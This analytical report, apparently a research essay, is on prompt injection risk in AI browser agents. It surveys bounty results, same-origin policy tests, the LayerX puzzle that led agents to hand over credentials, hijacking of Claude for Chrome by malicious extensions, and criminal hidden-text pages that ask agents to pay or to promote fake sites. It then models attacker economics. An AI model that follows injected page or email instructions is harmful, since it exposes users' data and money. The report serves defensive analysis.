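The highest rate for any model was 14.29 percent. In the computer-use scenarios, attacks succeeded 0.07 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each. Shade's success rates in computer use were 7.14 percent against Opus 4.8 and 2.25 percent against Sonnet 5, so the bounty rates were about 100 and 30 times lower. At first sight, this strongly supports Anthropic, because skilled people working on unfamiliar scenarios, without knowing the model, did far worse than Shade, a program that had practiced on the test.

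But part of the difference comes from how the bounty counted successes. Each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, with no limit on failures. Someone who failed 50 times and then found a reliable attack would add one success to the total. Shade could reuse a reliable attack, and every success counted. The two tests also used different scenarios, and the bounty had only three for computer use. Anthropic did not publish how many scenarios participants broke, which would have better measured what a persistent attacker could achieve.

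The bounty also lacked many of the conditions that Anthropic's argument depends on. It hid the model's name but gave participants a defined scenario to attack. They could also fail repeatedly without a security team blocking their account or a suspicious user deleting their emails. The results therefore provide no evidence about how much the risk of detection protects real users.

Other experiments suggest that attackers can succeed without knowing much about their target, though knowledge helps. MELON, a defense that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions. Attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and 95 percent when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. The attacks that transferred from Opus 4.5 to other models in the 2026 competition also suggest that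 attackers don't need detailed knowledge of the target.

Attackers can also study commercial browser agents more easily than Anthropic's argument implies, because they can test emails on their own accounts. They still won't know what a particular victim will ask the agent to do, which emails the agent will open or which permissions the victim has granted. This probably makes attacks tested this way less reliable, especially if they have to fit the user's task closely, but it matters less for common requests such as summarizing unread mail.

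Attackers can also hide their failed attempts from the victim by rehearsing on their own account. In the one computer-use scenario where Opus 5 was vulnerable, an attacker who sent untested emails to a single victim would need about 13 on average to succeed, and the victim might well notice. An attacker who rehearsed could send only the email that worked. Anthropic could still detect the rehearsal by monitoring the attacker's account, but it gives no figures on how often it does. Detection is harder still if the attacker spreads attempts across many users, each of whom sees only one.

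## Attacks on released browsers and on the open web

Once a company releases a browser agent, anyone can test it. Outsiders found some weaknesses to the ordinary prompt injection that OpenAI and Anthropic measure. They also found weaknesses in the browser around the model and in how the product recognizes a request from its own user. Readers can learn little about these from the published attack success rates.

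### Two patches for Comet

In August 2025, the browser company Brave reported that web pages could inject instructions into Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity. According to TechSpot's *Researchers warn of security flaws in AI-powered browsers*, Brave said the underlying problem was that agents could not reliably tell a user's commands from background material on a page. Perplexity tried twice to patch Comet, but Brave said the fixes were still incomplete.

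Brave has its own AI assistant and competes with Perplexity, so it had an interest in publicizing the flaw. But OpenAI and Anthropic test their own products for the same basic weakness. The two incomplete patches also resemble Anthropic's experience, in which safeguards that stopped one set of attacks did little against the next.

### Carrying data from one site to another

Browsers keep websites apart with a rule called the same-origin policy, where an origin is roughly a site's address. If a user has a bank's page and an attacker's page open, the policy stops code on the attacker's page from reading or changing the bank's page. It also applies when one page embeds another in a frame, as many sites do with advertisements.

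The policy restricts code on web pages, but an agent acts for the user, who can read and type on any page. An attacker's code cannot read a bank's page, but an injection might cause the agent to read it and enter what it finds on the attacker's site.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products in January and February 2026 to find out which made this possible. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without agent mode.

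| Product | Reads embedded pages from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks | Follows simple instructions on a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | yes | no |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | yes | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | yes, except passwords | no |
| ChatGPT Atlas, no agent mode | no | with permission | with permission |
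| Brave Leo AI | no | no | no |
| Edge with Copilot | no | no | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no |

Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed a data theft only against Atlas in agent mode. The outer page could steal data from a page embedded in it, and vice versa. Theft from the outer page is more worrying because a malicious advertisement could take data from the page around it, whereas embedded pages rarely contain secrets. Many sites refuse to load in a frame or don't recognize the user's login there.

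Claude for Chrome, Chrome with Gemini and Comet had the access that such a theft requires, but the researchers had no working injection for them and had not tried to develop a sophisticated one. They were studying what would happen once an injection succeeded, and they concluded that the same-origin policy would no longer protect users of these products.

Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome had further abilities that would help an attacker. Both could read passwords that appear on screen as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code on any page, including embedded pages, which would make it especially dangerous if an attacker used it to forge the user's actions on another site.

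Browser agents may also mislead users without any injection. Atlas, Chrome with Gemini and Comet drew on earlier conversations when answering questions about a new page, so if a user once asked about a fake banking site, the agent might later give that site's phone number as the bank's real one.

Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged with the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The objection is partly fair, because in the basic test of page instructions the user had asked the agent to do what the page said. But OpenAI expects some injections to succeed, so it still matters what a hijacked agent can access. According to the University of Washington, Perplexity also declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Microsoft, whose browser was among the more restrictive, partly funded the study through gifts.

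The companies' published tests cover only part of this weakness. OpenAI had tested ChatGPT agent against data theft, but such a test measures how often an injection works, not how well the browser contains an agent that has already followed one. The tests don't cover the poisoned memory, because the agent never follows a planted instruction in that attack.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that each website should be a separate trust zone with its own private data, and that agentic browsers let data flow between these zones without adequate controls. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that existing products frequently violated the policy by moving data between sites, even when they weren't under attack. They built a safeguard called SOPGuard for an open-source browser. It asks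 for approval before the agent sends data to a different origin.

Enforcing the same-origin policy on agents would not be enough. *SPIDES* (2026) gives the example of a private message on a social network that tells the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. The address and the profile belong to the same site, so the policy would not block the copying. Users also want many transfers between sites, such as copying a flight time into a calendar. Asking for approval each time would add to the interruptions that make people approve requests without reading them.

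### A game that ended with stolen credentials

LayerX, a browser security company, tested six products with a web page containing a puzzle. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, which taught the agents that normal rules did not apply. The last step directed them to a work account on GitHub, a site for storing code, where all six copied login credentials and handed them over. LayerX published the results in June 2026, several months after reporting them to the vendors.

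| Product | Reported to vendor | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | October 30, 2025 | Fixed |
| Perplexity Comet | October 20, 2025 | Report closed or ignored |
| Fellou | October 30, 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | October 30, 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | October 30, 2025 | No response |
| Claude's Chrome extension | January 26, 2026 | Patch failed |

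Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, gave the same account of the vendors' responses, attributing it to LayerX.

The credentials were in a plain text file that LayerX had set up for the test, so no real user lost anything. LayerX doesn't report how many attempts it needed, so the six-out-of-six result shows that the same trick could work on products from six companies, but doesn't give an attack success rate for any of them.

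OpenAI and Anthropic test attacks that steal data through a malicious page. In most published tests, though, the user asks for something like a summary of their email, and the attack pulls the agent away from that task. Here, the user asked the agent to play the game, which meant following the page's instructions. A model trained to ignore instructions on web pages would have to decide which ones were part of the game and which went too far.

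Anthropic's auto mode might do better here, because its action classifier should flag copying credentials from a work account as unrelated to the user's request for a puzzle. But Anthropic introduced auto mode in the browser extension after LayerX reported the flaw, so "patch failed" doesn't establish whether auto mode stops the attack.

LayerX recommends a simpler defense in which the agent asks the user before reading anything from a logged-in account. In its test, the agents copied the credentials without asking. Confirmations like Operator's cover actions with outside effects, so they might not catch an agent that is only reading.

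### Requests the user never made

In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security found a way to control Claude for Chrome without deceiving the model. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that any other extension in the same browser could make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The Claude extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it did not check whether a click came from the user. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical when the user had let Claude act without asking, because Claude would then read the data silently.

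In September, a second report, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026), described how malicious extensions could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome.

The published attack success rates don't cover this route. Anthropic's browser tests cover attacks in which the user's request is genuine and the attacker controls something the agent reads, whereas Manifold's attack fakes the user's request. A probe would find no injection, and Claude would appear to an action classifier to be doing what the user asked. Even a model that resisted every injection could be vulnerable, so the fix has to be made in the software that receives the click.

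The attacker must get the victim to install a malicious extension, which is much harder than sending an email. Such an extension can also do harm without an AI agent, but browsers limit it to the permissions the user has granted. If it controlled Claude, it could gain access to accounts the user never meant to share with it.

### Pages that ask agents for money

Outside controlled research, criminals have begun to plant prompt injections on websites. In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns. The first used a website that looked like documentation for programming software. Hidden text told AI agents that they needed a $3 license key to fix an error, and gave them a way to pay by card or cryptocurrency. The attacker had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites.

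The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text told AI models to treat the fake site's address as the official one and rank it first in their answers. A recommendation could send a person to the fake site, so the attacker could benefit even if no agent made a payment.

Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid for the license key: two Llama models from Meta, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the fake DeBank site as genuine in one version of the test. No model did so when it also had the official site for comparison.

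Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", but the agent ran in a sandbox with no real money. The test shows that text written by an actual criminal can work on some current models, but not that it worked on anyone's agent outside the laboratory. A commercial browser agent would also have safeguards that Zscaler's lacked.

The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but in larger amounts than the scam requested. Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks. The site also showed its payment options to human developers, so a payment of the requested amount would not show whether a person or an agent had sent it.

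Unit 42, a research team at another security company, Palo Alto Networks, had found similar attempts months earlier. Its March 2026 report, *Fooling AI Agents*, describes twelve cases. One page had instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, another to buy running shoes, and a third to make a donation. The shoe site is also on Zscaler's list, so the two reports partly describe the same activity.

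The most elaborate example was a scam advertisement for military glasses. Its page contained 24 attempts, hidden by several methods, to make an automated reviewer approve the advertisement. The target was an advertising checker rather than a browser agent. Unit 42 considered this misuse plausible but knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working review system.

### How much injected text is on the web

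Individual cases don't show how common these pages are. Unit 42 gives percentages for the attackers' aims, with 28.6 percent trying to produce irrelevant output and 14.2 percent trying to destroy data, but it doesn't give the total number of pages. The data destruction figure could therefore represent a handful of pages or thousands.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, for familiar prompt injection phrases. It used its Gemini model to judge their purpose and had people check the results. Many of the injections were harmless, such as jokes telling an AI assistant to change its tone or requests not to read the site. Others were meant to make assistants promote a business. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, and most of those looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

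Google found few signs that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers had published. But detections in its malicious category rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the number of detections, so the increase could involve few pages. It also covers only three months and may not continue at that rate.

Khodayari and colleagues found 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages by combining their search of Common Crawl with results from two services that scan internet-connected computers. An injection could have more than one aim.

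| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI's output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Detect automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Override the AI's instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Fewer than one injection in a thousand was an attempt to steal data. Most of the others were crude, and 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the collection. A typical injection told the AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers.

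Many of these injections are also older than the products they might affect. The researchers looked up archived copies of the affected Common Crawl pages from a year before their October 2025 snapshot, and about two thirds already contained an injection. Neither Operator nor Claude for Chrome had been released by then, so the people who wrote the injections were presumably thinking of data scrapers and chatbots.

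Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarize pages containing them. The models followed the injection in 3.9 percent of runs when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1 percent when they received its HTML code, which contains clues that text is hidden. Small models were the most vulnerable. The closed-source commercial models complied in 5 of 800 runs, or 0.6 percent. These rates are for summarizing a page, so they don't estimate how often a browser agent would carry out a harmful action.

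The scans suggest that an agent browsing public websites in early 2026 would seldom have encountered a competent attack. They provide much less evidence about inboxes, private documents and social media, because Common Crawl skips pages that require a login. They can also miss attacks on public pages, because an attacker can show the injection only to AI agents and send a harmless page to everyone else, including Common Crawl. Barracuda found injections in phishing emails, so attackers already use at least one channel that these scans don't cover.

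### Confirmed harm by late 2026

Public reports document many successful demonstrations and thousands of injected pages, but very little confirmed harm. None of the investigations described here identifies a user who lost money or data because a criminal's injection hijacked their browser agent. Researchers carried out the successful attacks on Atlas, Comet and Claude's extension, and the payments Zscaler reported took place in its own sandbox.

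One reported loss may be an exception. Rescana, a security company, cites a LinkedIn post titled "Morse Code Tricked AI Agents into Wiring $175K in Crypto". But a social media post is weak evidence on its own, and the title doesn't show whether browser agents were involved.

Incident databases can make the record look worse than it is, because some entries present research findings as actual harm to users. The OECD, an international economic organization, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarize and classify news reports. Its entry on Zscaler's findings, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), refers to "financial losses", although Zscaler documented no victim. Its entry on LayerX's demonstration, *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), classes it as an incident in which harm had already occurred, although the demonstration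 used only test credentials.

Real harm might also go unrecorded. People could not see 87 percent of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, so a victim who went back to the page would probably notice nothing wrong. The agent may finish the requested task without mentioning anything else it did. A bank or email provider would see the agent's actions as coming from the customer's own logged-in account. A victim who later found that someone had used their password would be more likely to suspect ordinary phishing than prompt injection.

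Some losses are too small or too vague to prompt an investigation. Few people would trace an unexplained $3 charge to a line of hidden text, and a user whose agent recommended an inferior product may never learn that the seller influenced the recommendation. The evidence can also disappear. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited the pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone.

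OpenAI and Anthropic are better able to find such cases because they can compare what an agent read with what it did next. But their published success rates come from tests, not from a count of attacks on their users.

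## Why attackers' effort and the attack surface grow with users

Confirmed harm from hijacked browser agents is still rare. The agents may be hard to hijack, or they may have had too few users to be worth an attacker's effort. If having few users has protected them, that protection will weaken as the products grow, and the attack success rates from the pilots will understate the risk.

The argument for this view has four steps:

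1. An attack has a fixed cost. Someone has to find wording that works, test it and arrange a way to profit, and this costs about the same however many agents read the result.
2. The return rises with the number of agents that encounter the attack.
3. An attack that would lose money against a small pilot can therefore make money against a popular product.
4. Attackers who expect a larger return will put in more work, and more work raises the success rate.

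### A break-even calculation

Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to develop. One percent of an agent's users encounter it, 1 percent of those encounters succeed, and each success is worth $50 to the attacker. These numbers are invented, but they show how the parts fit together:

expected return = users × share who encounter the attack × success rate × value per success

Each user is worth half a cent to the attacker on average (0.01 × 0.01 × $50). Attacking a pilot with 1,000 users, the size of Anthropic's first Claude for Chrome pilot, would return $5. The attack breaks even at 2 million users.

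| Users | Return at a 1% success rate | Return at a 0.1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5 | $0.50 |
| 2 million | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 10 million | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| 20 million | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 million | $500,000 | $50,000 |

Some agents have already passed the 2 million mark. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21, 2026, that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with the company's Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). Some of them may hardly use it, but 10 million is 10,000 times the size of Anthropic's first pilot. OpenAI offered Dots only on its more expensive plans from September until December 2, when it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Dots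 can browse, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects.

Suppose a developer cut the success rate from 1 to 0.1 percent while its product grew from 1,000 to 10 million users. The expected return would still rise from $5 to $5,000, because the number of users would grow 10,000-fold while the success rate fell only tenfold. This attack costs more than $5,000, so an attacker who wanted a profit would wait until the product had 20 million users, but any attack that costs less than $5,000 would still be profitable. Better safeguards stop some attacks from working and make others not worth attempting.

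Real costs may be far below $10,000. An attacker who spent $100 would break even at 20,000 users, and the hidden text Zscaler found on fake documentation pages probably cost little to write. Cheap, crude attacks can therefore appear early, and most of the injections researchers have found on the open web are crude. User growth matters more for expensive attacks.

Growth in users can also change which attack is most profitable. Suppose the same attacker could spend $50,000 instead and succeed in 3 percent of encounters. This more expensive attack would lose $20,000 with 2 million users, but above 4 million it would be more profitable than the cheaper one. With 10 million users, it would earn $100,000 after costs, compared with $40,000 for the cheaper attack. Users would then face a 3 percent success rate, even though the agent and its safeguards had not changed. The 1 percent measured in the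 pilot would have been accurate only for the attackers a pilot attracts.

Revised injections did far better than the originals in Chen and colleagues' tests, but extra effort does not always help this much. Thousands of attempts against Opus 5 in computer use broke only one scenario. Automated attackers like AutoInject reduce the effort required, so an attacker needs fewer users to make an attack worthwhile.

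### One email, a thousand inboxes

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, since "the same email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarizes it". Sending more copies of an email costs the attacker almost nothing.

The remark describes an email that always works, which is rare. The same card reports results on a Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, in which Fable 5.1 had no safeguards specific to prompt injection. Single attempts succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 1.0 percent. At the single-attempt rate, an email sent to a thousand inboxes would hijack about one agent on average.

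The average success rate doesn't show how the successes are distributed across emails, which matters because an attacker can test emails on their own account first. Testing hardly helps if every email has the same small chance of working, but if one email in a thousand works on every agent, the attacker can find that email and send it to everybody.

Real attacks probably fall somewhere in between. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only one scenario, where they worked 7.5 percent of the time. An attacker who found a similar weakness in email summaries could expect about 75 successes from a thousand inboxes.

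### Monoculture

In computer security, a monoculture is a large population of computers with the same weaknesses. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft had created one. Windows accounted for 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the US in 2002. Worms such as Slammer spread rapidly because they "did not have to guess much" about the next machine.

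Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversity. A spare computer protects its owner against random faults, because two machines seldom fail at once, but not against an attack that works on both. Only a different kind of computer could resist that attack. The trade association that published the report was not neutral, since it had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the US antitrust case against the company, but the reasoning about shared flaws still holds.

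Users of one browser agent may have even more in common than Windows users did, because the developer runs the same few models and safeguards for all of them. Competition between developers adds only limited diversity, because attacks that beat a strong model often work on others too. Being small therefore only partly protects a product, since an attacker who has developed an injection for a popular agent can try it on a pilot with almost no extra effort.

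Geer and colleagues considered the worst case to be a cascade, in which each infected computer infects others. A hijacked agent with access to email could forward the injection to the user's contacts, whose own agents might read it and do the same. None of the attacks on released products described earlier spread this way. But agents like Dots, which continuously read and send email, have the abilities such an attack would need.

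### The case of Macintosh malware

Apple's computers offer a historical test, because for years they had few users and little malware. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to predict when this would change. An article carried by MacSurfer in 2012 explains the calculation. O'Donnell assumed that everyone except Mac users ran antivirus software, which stopped 80 percent of new malware, and that Mac users ran none. If *f* is the market share of other computers and *v* is the value of infecting one machine, attackers are indifferent between the two targets when:

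(1 − 0.8) × f × v = (1 − f) × v

The value cancels out, leaving *f* = 5/6. Macs would become an attractive target once they made up a sixth of all computers, or about 17 percent.

Criminals attacked sooner than that. In April 2012, the Flashback trojan infected around 700,000 Macs when their market share was about 11 percent, as Rik Farrow noted in ;login:'s *Musings* (2012). O'Donnell attributed this to antivirus software having become more effective than he had assumed, which made other computers less rewarding to attack. In a test from March 2012, the weakest product detected 93.1 percent of malware samples and the best 99.7 percent. The threshold for Macs falls to 6.5 percent if the equation uses a detection rate of 93 percent, and to 0.3 percent if it uses 99.7 percent. Because the threshold varies this much, it can't reliably predict when attacks will start, so Flashback supports the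 direction of O'Donnell's argument but not its numbers. O'Donnell also acknowledged that he had left out the effort of learning to attack a new system and had treated every computer as equally valuable.

Other accounts support the idea that fixed costs protected Macs. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, pointed out that a 2007 project had already shown Mac software to be full of exploitable flaws. Criminals took little interest until around 2011, when Apple's share passed 5 percent. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* reported that Macs and Windows PCs took about the same effort to break into, but criminals could buy ready-made malware for Windows and had to build their own tools for Macs.

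Flashback succeeded partly because of market share and partly because it used a flaw in Java that Apple left unpatched for 48 days after Oracle, Java's developer, released a fix. Slow patching can expose a platform to attack while it is still too small to attract attackers by size alone.

*Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) gives another example from O'Donnell's work, in which Macs have 4 percent of the market and Windows has 85 percent. If attacks on Macs fail 80 percent of the time, criminals will still prefer Windows unless it stops more than 99 percent of attacks. Windows has about 21 times as many users, so it has to be about 21 times harder to attack before Macs become the better target.

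Arce then extends the analysis by letting users choose between two platforms, knowing that malware may spoil the benefits of the larger one. In equilibrium:

own share / rival's share = √(rival's vulnerability / own vulnerability)

Vulnerability here is the chance that an attack succeeds. A platform with four times its rival's users would have to be 16 times less vulnerable to keep them. The square root appears because market share counts twice in the attacker's payoff, as the chance that a user is on the platform and as the size of the network the malware can exploit. Arce had in mind malware that spreads from one user to another. O'Donnell's simple proportion fits better for an injection that stops at the agent that reads it.

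### Why most possible attacks never come

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why most internet users escape harm despite having weaknesses that look profitable to exploit. Someone who attacks millions of people has to make a profit across all of them, including those on whom the attack fails, whereas security advice often assumes that an attacker will find a user's weakest point. Knowing a dog's name may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost much more than the accounts would yield.

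Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, develops this into an account of which attacks can grow. An attack is scalable if reaching twice as many users adds little to its cost. If *C(N)* is the cost of attacking *N* users:

C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

Bulk phishing meets this condition, but an attack that requires research on each victim does not, because its cost rises in proportion to the number of victims. Herley made this distinction earlier in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. In 2010, he told a conference that when rewards grow faster than costs, "you attack everyone as often as possible", according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.

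A general-purpose injection in an email or on a web page is clearly scalable. An injection that mentions the victim's colleagues or current project used to require a person's time, but a language model can now do much of that research and writing. Herley's boundary between scalable and non-scalable attacks may therefore have moved in the attacker's favor.

Attackers who gain access still have difficulty turning it into money. Herley explains that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", who accept a reversible payment and send it on by an irreversible method. Each mule is useful only once or twice, and the shortage of mules limits theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does. Infected computers in developed countries sold for only $100 to $180 per thousand. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 but apparently earned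 its owners just $2.7 million.

By this standard, the $50 per success in the break-even example looks generous. The table keeps the other assumptions and changes only the value.

| Value of one success | Users needed to recover $10,000 |
|---|---|
| $50, as in the example | 2 million |
| $3, the price of the fake license key that Zscaler found | 33 million |
| $0.15, roughly the old price of an infected computer | 670 million |

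If an agent can pay in cryptocurrency, the attacker may not need a money mule, which would make the higher values more realistic. But large payments are more likely to trigger a confirmation or attract the user's attention, so the attacker may have to settle for small ones.

Attackers also have to find people worth attacking. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 10,000 is a viable target and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to profit. To reach that rate, the attacker must find a characteristic about 500 times more common among viable targets than among everyone else. The difficulty depends on the proportion of people who are viable targets, not on their total number.

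Wider adoption makes agent users easier to reach. If Anthropic's 1,000 pilot users had all lived in the US and Canada, which have roughly 380 million inhabitants, someone emailing people there at random would have needed about 380,000 messages to reach one of them. With 10 million users, about 38 messages would be enough. Florêncio and Herley's objection therefore limits the argument but doesn't refute it. Most technically possible attacks on agents will probably remain unprofitable. The exceptions will be attacks that are cheap to deliver, work on many agents and produce money directly, and these benefit most from growth in users.

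Herley's analysis covers only attackers who want money. A spy or a stalker may accept a large loss to reach one person. Macs attracted such attackers too. Farrow describes SabPub, a trojan from the same period as Flashback that was a tool for spying on selected people. More users make it more likely that this kind of attacker's target has an agent. A given diplomat or executive was probably not among the first 1,000 testers of Claude for Chrome, but could easily be among 10 million users of a later product.

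### What widens the attack surface

An agent usually gains new abilities as it gains users. In its December 2025 post on Atlas, OpenAI wrote that a browser agent becomes "a higher-value target" as it helps users get more done. OpenAI also described the surface where the agent might encounter hostile instructions as "effectively unbounded", with examples including attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and social media posts.

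Expansions after a pilot affect the risk in different ways.

| Change | More encounters with attacks | Higher success rate | More harm per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| More websites | yes | no direct effect | no direct effect |
| More languages | yes | possibly | no direct effect |
| More connected accounts | yes | possibly | yes |
| Saved logins | possibly | no direct effect | yes |
| Unblocked categories, such as finance | yes | no direct effect | yes |
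| Fewer confirmations | no direct effect | yes | possibly |

Claude in Chrome has changed in several of these ways since its pilot. For example, it asks for fewer confirmations and can access financial sites. Language may also matter, because a model that understands a language less well might be worse at recognizing an attack written in it. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 notes that the model's output quality varies by language.

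Connecting more accounts to an agent multiplies the possible attacks because an injection can arrive through one account and cause harm in another. An agent connected only to email has one combination of entry point and target, since the inbox is both. With three accounts there are nine combinations, and with ten there are 100. Many would be useless to an attacker, but the developer has to consider them all.

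These changes can matter as much as new users. Suppose new features raised the share of users who encounter the attack from 1 to 3 percent and the value of a success from $50 to $150. The $10,000 attack would then break even at about 222,000 users instead of 2 million.

The mix of users also changes. Geer and colleagues observed that computers were spreading mostly to people with little technical knowledge, so the average user's skill was falling as the machines became more powerful. Unlike Anthropic's pilot testers, later customers include people who have never heard of prompt injection and may be less likely to notice a suspicious request for approval.

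Companies and users can reduce the attack surface. Anthropic lets administrators of business accounts restrict its Chrome extension to approved domains. OpenAI recommends using Atlas logged out when a task doesn't require an account. It also advises against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent.

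### What defenders gain from scale

Defense has fixed costs as well. A $10 million security program would cost $10,000 per user in a 1,000-person pilot, but only $1 per user in a product with 10 million users. A successful product can pay for more testers, better monitors and more training than a pilot could justify.

Defenders also learn about attacks sooner when a product has more users. Suppose that one in 10,000 encounters with the $10,000 attack, which has a 1 percent success rate, leads to a report. In a pilot with 1,000 users, only ten people would encounter the attack, and almost certainly nobody would report it. With 10 million users, 100,000 people would encounter it if nobody stopped it, but the first report would arrive after about 10,000 encounters, when the attacker would have had around 100 successes, worth $5,000. If the company could block the attack at that moment, the attacker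 would lose money however many users the product had.

In practice, a block takes time, so the speed of the attack matters. If the 100,000 encounters were spread evenly over ten days, the first report would come after about a day. If the company needed another day to respond, the attacker would earn about $10,000 and just break even. If all the encounters happened within one day, the attack would be over before the block arrived and would earn the full $50,000. The attacker therefore does best by reaching everyone at once. Herley points out that attacks on this scale are hard to hide and attract competing criminals.

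The calculation depends heavily on the reporting rate. Many victims would notice nothing, so the developers' own monitoring is probably more important than complaints from users. Anthropic and OpenAI can both improve their defenses by studying attacks seen in real use, but a small pilot produces few of these. Neither company's announcement gives the number of attacks found this way or how long they ran before anyone noticed.

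Central control also reduces the danger of monoculture, because a central update to an agent's model or monitors can protect every user at once. In 2003, a Windows patch helped only the owners who installed it.

Herley suggests making attacks harder to scale, which could also work for agents. Banks could create phantom accounts that waste criminals' effort. An agent developer could run decoy agents, each with its own inbox, that would report any injection they received. Herley also mentions address space layout randomization, which places a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory, so an attack that works on one computer may fail on the next. Similarly, if an agent's safeguards varied between users, an email that an attacker had tested on a single account might fail on others.

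These advantages can reduce the risk to each user while the total harm increases. In the example with improved safeguards, the attacker's expected return fell from half a cent per user to a twentieth of a cent, but the total return rose from $5 to $5,000. Someone deciding whether to install the agent can reasonably look at the risk per user, but the developer, banks and regulators also have to deal with the total harm, which can keep growing even if each new version is safer than the last.

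## What a pilot without known incidents can show

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave their first browser agents to small groups to observe real use before a wider release. Such a pilot may end without anyone having recorded a successful prompt injection. Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as flight controls and reactor shutdown systems, have long studied how much a record without failures proves. Their reasoning works only under certain conditions, and an injection pilot doesn't meet most of them.

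### When a clean record is good evidence

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a program that has run for some time without failing. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant average rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. If the program has already run for a time *t₀*, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is:

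t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program with 1,000 clean hours has an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a 1 percent chance of another 100,000.

The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, allows engineers to treat an existing component as "proven in use" on the strength of its history. According to Omron, a maker of industrial automation equipment, such a claim requires historical failure data, plus analysis and testing if the earlier conditions of use differ in any way from the new ones. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, explain what the underlying statistics require of software. Three of their conditions matter most here:

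- The chance of failure stays constant over time.
- Future use has the same mix of inputs as past use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist on an identical mix, not merely a similar one.
- Someone detects and records every failure.

The calculation also assumes that the program stays the same. If these assumptions hold, dividing three by the number of clean trials gives the highest plausible failure rate, as it did for Anthropic's browser tests.

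If 1,000 pilot users run 100 sessions each without an incident, the true rate could still be 3 in 100,000 sessions. At that rate, there would be about 300 incidents in the next 10 million sessions, which a product with 10 million users would reach after one session per user. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only a 1 percent chance of getting through those 10 million sessions without an incident. The formula deliberately assumes an observer with no prior opinion. A company with good reasons to trust its product could claim more, but that claim would rest mostly on those reasons rather than on the pilot.

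### Quiet sessions test very little

The 100,000 sessions put an upper limit on the rate of incidents in use like the pilot's. They don't show how well the agent resists attacks, because most sessions may not have contained one. Littlewood and Strigini recommend a separate measure, the probability of failure on demand, for systems that act only when something else has gone wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. A year in which nobody needed the shutdown system provides no evidence that it works.

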